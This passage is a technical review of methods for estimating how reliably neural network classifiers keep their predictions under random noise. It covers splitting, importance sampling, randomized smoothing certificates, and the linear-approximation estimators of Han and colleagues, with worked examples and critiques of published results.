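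Splitting was tested on 500 safety properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that 172 of the properties could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of the rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters, splitting's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

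If failures are impossible, the levels never reach zero, so the program stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a chosen minimum. A result of zero doesn't prove that the true probability is below that minimum. The estimate is unbiased only if step 4 makes the copies independent, and with too few moves they remain alike. CIFAR-10 images needed more moves than MNIST digits for similar accuracy.

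*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a variant with a stated chance of error. At each step it replaces only the copy furthest from failure. With N copies, each step multiplies the estimate of q by 1 − 1/N, and the number of steps needed to reach a failure follows a known distribution. If no failure appears within a set number of steps, the tester concludes that q is below a chosen limit.

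With two copies, a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ and a 1% chance of error, 64 steps are enough. At 40 network evaluations per step, this takes about 2,600 evaluations, whereas plain sampling would need 46 billion clean copies. But the 1% is exact only if each replacement is an independent draw, and a finite number of random moves can only approximate one.

The method's errors on ACAS Xu, the aircraft-avoidance networks, suggest that this matters. With a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰, it passed 116 cases that an exact verifier also decided, and the verifier rejected 9 of them. Tit and colleagues attribute these errors to the limit being too high. But these networks have five inputs, so a failure region small enough to fall below this limit would span only about 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range. It seems more likely that the random moves missed larger regions.

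On MNIST with uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, the method passed 85% of images, while a verifier based on linear envelopes certified 22%. The verifier's result is certain and covers attacks as well as noise, so the gap includes images with failures too rare to make them fail the statistical test.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score gap with a measure of closeness to failure learned from labelled examples. On misclassified MNIST digits, conventional splitting with tuned settings consistently overestimated the probability, and its average error was 400 to 500 times that of *SCARCE*. *SCARCE* needs examples of failures before it can start, and these may be hard to find when failures are very rare.

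Their theory also lets the tester stop after any round, as long as each round's estimate isn't biased upwards. The chance that the running estimate ever reaches 20 times the true value is then at most 5%. This guarantee limits overestimates but doesn't rule out underestimates, which are more dangerous for safety.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws noisy copies from a different distribution, chosen to make failures common, and then corrects for the change. Each failing copy gets a weight equal to its probability density under the original noise divided by its density under the new noise. Copies that keep their label count as zero, and the average over all copies estimates q.

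For the running example at σ = 0.2, the natural choice is to centre the noise on the nearest boundary point, so that half the copies fail. A copy on the boundary gets a weight of exp(−m²/2σ²), about 4 × 10⁻⁶. About 570 copies then give the same accuracy as 350 million copies from plain sampling.

The estimate can be too low if the new distribution rarely reaches a failure region. Suppose a third label has a boundary at the same distance on the opposite side of the input, which doubles q. Noise centred on the first boundary crosses the other one with probability about 10⁻²³. The tester would report half the true value, even though the calculated error with 10,000 copies would be only 2.4%. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2021) warn of such "dangerous under-estimation" in safety tests of black-box systems. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a two-dimensional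 example in which methods that adjust the distribution as they go can easily miss one of three failure regions.

One remedy is to find the most likely failure points and sample around all of them, as Bai, Huang and colleagues do in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*. But a network can have too many of these points to list. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) reports a "huge" number for an MNIST network with only two layers of 20 units. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to find where to sample. It reports accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the method depends on the attack succeeding and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

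Language models pose a similar problem, because choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) is also classification, but the randomness comes from the input text instead of added noise. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that importance sampling beat extrapolation from the model's internal values, and that both beat plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied outputs with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ and found that importance sampling often found no text that triggered them and gave an estimate of zero.

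They instead apply splitting to the model's internal values. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting beat the best extrapolation method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. Splitting is also biased here because it samples from a fitted distribution of internal values instead of the true one.

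### Randomized smoothing

A lower bound on p under random noise can also guarantee robustness to chosen perturbations, but only for the majority vote over noisy copies that randomized smoothing uses. If p is the probability of the winning label at x, Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote. Moving the input by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, and the winning label keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) reaches zero. For a linear classifier with two labels, R is exactly m, as before.

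For a neural network, the guarantee applies only to the vote. The original network may still misclassify x or small regions right beside it.

Since p is unknown, Cohen and colleagues use a Clopper–Pearson lower bound instead. They pick the most common label from 100 noisy copies of the input, then draw another 100,000 to bound its probability, and abstain if the bound isn't above one half. If they used the same copies for both steps, a label that won partly by luck would also have an inflated count. *Double Down on Defense* uses the same two-stage procedure to protect perceptual hashes, which are short codes that identify near-copies of an image.

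The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet photographs. An image counts as certified if the vote is correct and the guaranteed radius is at least the one shown.

| Radius | Noise level σ | Images certified | Accuracy without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. To test how far the true limits of robustness exceeded the certified radii, Cohen and colleagues attacked the certified images with perturbations larger than those radii. The attacks succeeded on 17% of images at 1.5 times the radius and on 53% at twice the radius, so the true limit was less than double the certified radius for at least half of the images.

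The number of copies limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n), so R can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At 99.9% confidence, this limit is 3.2σ for 10,000 copies, 3.8σ for 100,000 and 4.3σ for a million. (The paper gives a figure of about 100,000 copies for a radius of 4σ, but its formula gives about 218,000.) Stronger noise raises the limit in proportion to σ, but it also makes the vote less accurate, as the table shows.

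Rare-event methods could in principle establish a higher p with fewer evaluations. Cohen and colleagues considered splitting but decided against it because it appeared to lack formal guarantees. An error in p would invalidate the certificate, and an attacker could exploit the error.

With many labels, the formula σΦ⁻¹(p) can be too cautious, because it treats all the rivals as a single label. A more general version also uses the runner-up's probability, p₂:

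R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If the winner has 45% of the votes and no rival has more than 5%, the simple formula gives no guarantee, while the general one gives a radius of 0.76σ. But the general formula requires an upper bound for every rival, and dividing α equally among ImageNet's 1,000 labels loosens each bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces the effective number of labels to between three and five. In its ImageNet tests with 10,000 copies, this kept most of the advantage that the simple formula has at small radii and separate bounds have at large ones.

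## Estimating the probability by treating the network as locally linear

Han and colleagues estimate p for a neural network by replacing each score gap with a linear approximation near the input, then applying the exact formula for a linear classifier. Unlike PROVEN's linear functions, these approximations need not bound the gap from above or below, so the estimate comes with no guarantee. The method needs far fewer network evaluations than sampling.

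### The Taylor estimator

The Taylor estimator uses the tangent at the input x, the linear function that matches the gap's value and slope there. It needs the network, x and the noise level σ. The steps are:

1. Compute the score gap g_i(x) for each rival label i.
2. Compute the gradient of each gap, which lists its slope with respect to every input coordinate.
3. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient. This gives an estimated distance to that rival's boundary.
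4. Divide the distances by σ and enter them in the multi-label formula Φ_R, using the angles between the gradients as the correlations.

The output is a single estimate of p. Suppose a network has two rival labels, with gaps of 2 and 3 and gradients of length 4 and 10. Dividing each gap by its gradient length gives estimated distances of 0.5 and 0.3, so the rival with the larger gap is closer. At σ = 0.2, these distances are 2.5σ and 1.5σ. If the gradients are perpendicular, the estimate of p is Φ(2.5) × Φ(1.5), or 0.927.

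### The MMSE estimator

A tangent can be a poor approximation even a short distance from the input. For example, a classifier of a single number x might have a score gap of 1 + x + 0.1 sin(50x). The gap is nearly a straight line with slope 1, but the sine term raises the slope at x = 0 to 6. For an input of 0 and σ = 0.5, the Taylor estimate is therefore Φ(1/3), or 0.63, while the true p is 0.975.

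Han and colleagues' second estimator instead fits the linear function with the smallest average squared error over the noise, so it is called MMSE, for "minimum mean squared error". The function's constant term is the average gap over noisy copies of the input. Its slope in each coordinate is the covariance between the gap and the noise in that coordinate, divided by σ². By Stein's lemma, these slopes equal the average gradient of the gap over the noisy copies.

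In practice, the program makes a few noisy copies of the input, averages their gaps and gradients, and continues from step 3. In the ripple example, the average gap is 1 and the average slope is almost exactly 1, so with enough copies the estimate is Φ(2), or 0.977.

The average gap is also the score gap of a smoothed network, which averages the scores over noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing instead counts how often the network assigns each label to the copies.

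### A closed formula for several labels

Sampling Φ_R is slow when there are many labels and makes the estimate hard to use in training. Han and colleagues therefore offer a simpler formula, the multivariate sigmoid:

p ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−z₁) + … + e^(−z_{C−1})),

where z_i is the estimated distance to boundary i divided by σ.

The derivation assumes perpendicular boundaries, so Φ_R is a product of separate values Φ(z_i). It then replaces each Φ(z) with the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), multiplies out the denominators, and drops the terms that involve two or more rivals, which are negligible when every z_i is large.

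The sigmoid is a rough substitute for Φ. With two labels, the error can reach 12 percentage points. For the network with distances of 2.5σ and 1.5σ, the formula gives 0.766 instead of 0.927. A standard correction is to multiply each z_i by about 1.7 first, which would give 0.916.

Han and colleagues nevertheless found that the formula closely matched Φ_R on a CIFAR-10 network whose boundaries were far from perpendicular. Dropping the extra terms may help. Under very strong noise, every z_i approaches zero and the formula gives 1/C for C labels, which is exactly right for a linear classifier whose labels have perpendicular weight vectors of equal length. With ten labels, the formula gives 1/10, while the product formula for perpendicular boundaries would give 1/512.

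### Errors for quadratic boundaries

Han and colleagues analyse the error for score gaps with a quadratic term:

g(x + η) = g(x) + u·η + ηᵀAη.

Here u is the gradient at x, and the eigenvalues of the matrix A measure how strongly the gap curves along each of d perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues are assumed to be nonnegative. Let λ_max be the largest eigenvalue and λ_mean the average.

For two labels the argument is short. The Taylor estimator ignores the quadratic term, which lies between 0 and λ_max times the squared length of the noise, or about λ_max dσ². It misjudges a noisy copy only if the linear part is negative by less than the quadratic term. The linear part is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖u‖, so its density never exceeds 0.40/(σ‖u‖). Therefore

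error of the Taylor estimate ≤ 0.40 · dσλ_max/‖u‖, approximately, for large d.

The bound doubles if the noise level or the curvature doubles, and halves if the slope doubles. At a fixed noise level per coordinate, it also grows with d because every coordinate can contribute curvature.

The MMSE estimator includes the average of the quadratic term, dσ²λ_mean, in its constant. Its published error bound has λ_max − λ_mean in place of λ_max, so the error vanishes in high dimensions if the gap curves equally in every direction. Han and colleagues expect the actual errors to be much smaller than either bound, because the quadratic term usually stays close to its average in high dimensions.

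The printed bounds need two corrections. First, Han and colleagues define σ as the total length of the noise, so its component along u is only about σ/√d. They overlook this in their proof, and their constant for two labels should be 0.40√d instead of 0.40. Second, for more than two labels, they multiply the error terms of all the rival labels, so a single flat boundary would make the bound zero, however curved the others were. Adding the terms gives a valid bound.

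These results are only a guide to networks built from rectified linear units, which have creases instead of smooth curvature.

### The one-half ceiling and a ball-shaped safe region

For two labels, the Taylor estimate of the probability that noise leaves the label unchanged is Φ(g(x)/(σ‖∇g(x)‖)). The gap g(x) is positive because the predicted label has the higher score at x, so the estimate is above one half at every noise level. This is correct for a linear classifier, but for a network the estimate stays above one half even if strong noise changes the label almost every time.

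Suppose the inputs with the same label as x form a ball of radius 2 in 3,072 dimensions, and x is 1 unit from its centre. The boundary distance is 1, as in the running example. Let the score gap be 4 minus the squared distance from the centre. At x the gap is 3 and its gradient has length 2, so the Taylor estimator estimates the boundary distance as 1.5. The MMSE column assumes enough copies for the averages to converge.

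| Noise level σ | Typical noise length | True p | Taylor estimate | MMSE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.031 | 1.7 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.032 | 1.8 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 55 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 554 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.00 |

At σ = 0.1, almost every noisy copy lands outside the ball, but the Taylor estimate of the failure probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹. If x were exactly at the centre, the gradient would be zero, so the estimated distance to the boundary would be infinite and the estimated robustness would be 1 at every noise level.

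Linearising at a better point doesn't remove the ceiling. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) describes the First Order Reliability Method, which engineers often use to study structural failures. The method takes the tangent at the most probable failure point, which for isotropic Gaussian noise is the boundary point nearest to the input. In the ball example, this corrects the distance from 1.5 to 1, but the estimate, Φ(1/σ), is still above one half. The Second Order Reliability Method adds the curvature at that point, which requires second derivatives and more computation.

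With more than two labels, the Taylor estimate can fall below one half, but the ceiling still applies to each rival taken alone.

The MMSE estimate avoids the ceiling in the ball example because the average gap turns negative once σ exceeds about 0.031. It doesn't always do so. Suppose 10% of noisy copies keep the label, with a gap of 30, and the other 90% change label, with a gap of −1. The average gap is 2.1, so the MMSE estimate is above one half, although p is 0.1.

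Both estimates can also be too low. In the earlier example, the error pocket is a ball of radius 1 centred 2 units from x. If the score gap is the squared distance from that centre minus 1, the Taylor estimate at σ = 1 is Φ(0.75), or 0.77, but the true p is practically 1. The MMSE estimate is correct here, but it can be too low when a few copies have very negative gaps. So neither estimate is a lower or an upper bound on p. Kofnov and colleagues' bounds are guaranteed, but their current method requires the noisy inputs to stay inside a box, and applying it to larger networks remains future work.

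### Accuracy on trained networks

Han and colleagues tested the estimators on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels. They trained linear classifiers and small convolutional networks on the first two, and used ResNet-18 networks and Vision Transformers on the CIFAR datasets. Their reference value for p was the share of an image's 10,000 noisy copies that kept their label. Most tests covered 10,000 images, but the Vision Transformer tests covered only 100 because sampling was so slow.

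The MMSE estimates were the most accurate on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and the Taylor estimates were nearly as accurate. Both became less accurate as σ increased. On the linear classifiers, both were accurate at every noise level, as expected.

Small errors at low noise are weak evidence, because p is close to 1 there for nearly every image and any method that returns values near 1 does well. The reference also uses only 10,000 copies, so it can't test estimates of very rare failures.

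The MMSE estimates stayed accurate at higher noise levels on smoother networks. Han and colleagues trained several ResNet-18 networks with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which has the same effect as training on an unlimited number of noisy copies of each image. A stronger penalty makes the network closer to linear around each image. The strongest penalty also reduced the networks' accuracy on clean images from 94% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

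Independent evidence is scarce. Zhao's 2025 survey lists 15 papers on estimating probabilistic robustness, but not the one by Han and colleagues. Zhao also noted that no benchmark for such methods existed at the time.

### Run times

Han and colleagues timed each method on 50 CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-18 at σ = 0.1. "Batched" means the processor handles many copies at once.

| Method | Noisy copies per image | CPU, one at a time | GPU, one at a time | GPU, batched |
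|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 10,000 | 1 h 41 min 11 s | 19 min 56 s | 35 s |
| Taylor | None | 8 s | 2 s | Under 1 s |
| MMSE | 5 | 41 s | 6 s | 2 s |

On a CPU, the Taylor estimator was about 760 times as fast as sampling, and the MMSE estimator was about 150 times as fast. The paper's text reports speedups of 35 and 17 times, which match the batched GPU times. Sampling takes less than a second per image on a modern GPU, so the savings matter mostly for large collections of images or slow hardware.

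The MMSE timings used 5 copies, whereas the accuracy tests used 500. Han and colleagues found that the estimate settles after 5 to 10 copies. If a network needed 500 copies, the CPU time would be about 70 minutes, not much less than for sampling.

According to the paper, each MMSE copy also takes three times as much arithmetic as a sampling copy, for one forward and one backward pass through the network. The CPU times imply a factor of about 13, probably because each of the ten labels needs its own gradient. If so, the factor would be larger with 100 or 1,000 labels.

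### Softmax confidence as a substitute

Most classifiers already report a confidence, using softmax to convert their scores into probabilities for the labels. Applying the multivariate sigmoid to the raw score gaps gives exactly this confidence. Unlike the robustness estimate, softmax doesn't divide the gaps by the gradient lengths or by σ.

Without those divisions, softmax confidence can change even when p does not. In the running example, the gap is 1 and the softmax confidence is 73%. Multiplying the weights and constant by ten leaves p unchanged but raises the confidence to 99.995%. Han and colleagues show that softmax matches their closed formula for a linear classifier if all the gap gradients have the same length k and the scores are first divided by σk. Ordinary softmax confidence omits this division, so it stays the same at every noise level.

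It was the least accurate estimator in their tests. Its correlation with the MMSE estimate was weak on ordinary networks and only mild on the smoothest ones.

They also tested whether a small network could tell images with high MMSE estimates from images with low ones. From each CIFAR-10 class they took the 25 images with the highest estimates and the 25 with the lowest, 500 in all. After training on 90% of these, the network classified 92% of the remaining images correctly. When they chose the groups by softmax confidence instead, the same kind of network got 58%. On CIFAR-100 the results were 74% and 55%.

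The test measures whether the two groups look different, not how well either number predicts label changes under noise. Images with high MMSE estimates tended to be bright, with an object that stood out from the background, while those with low estimates had neutral colours and little contrast. A small network can easily learn this difference. The CIFAR-10 test also had only 50 images, so 58% is 29 correct answers, and random guessing does at least that well about one time in six. The direct comparison with sampling is better evidence against softmax.

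Later work partly supports this conclusion. *APEX* (2026) added noise to a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's internal values and measured how much noise it took to change the prediction. During training, the average confidence kept rising while the required noise stayed about the same. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large score gap at a point and still change arbitrarily steeply nearby, but it does not show that such classifiers are common.

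*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) was less favourable to consistency measures. It found that, on clean images, checking whether a prediction survives mild perturbations was "a costlier and noisier re-expression of confidence". Whether the label changed depended mostly on the original score gap. Consistency added information only when noise or an attack had already made the network overconfident in a wrong label. But that paper used consistency to judge whether predictions were correct, while Han and colleagues wanted to know whether they were stable. They had expected robustness to go with accuracy too, but didn't find that it did.

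### Differences between classes

A network can be much more robust on some classes than on others. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, images of frogs kept their label under noise much more often than images of airplanes. On a Fashion-MNIST network, sandals were much more robust than pullovers. The MMSE estimates and the sampling results had very similar distributions within each class, so the differences don't come from the linear approximation. Han and colleagues also found differences between classes on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

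The network may default to the frog label in noise, as Mohapatra and colleagues' networks appeared to do with one class, so the frog result doesn't necessarily mean that it recognises noisy images of frogs well.

Robustness to attacks also varies by class. *GF-Score* (2026), which computes a certified robustness score for each class, found that cats had the lowest score in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models and automobiles had the highest in 10.
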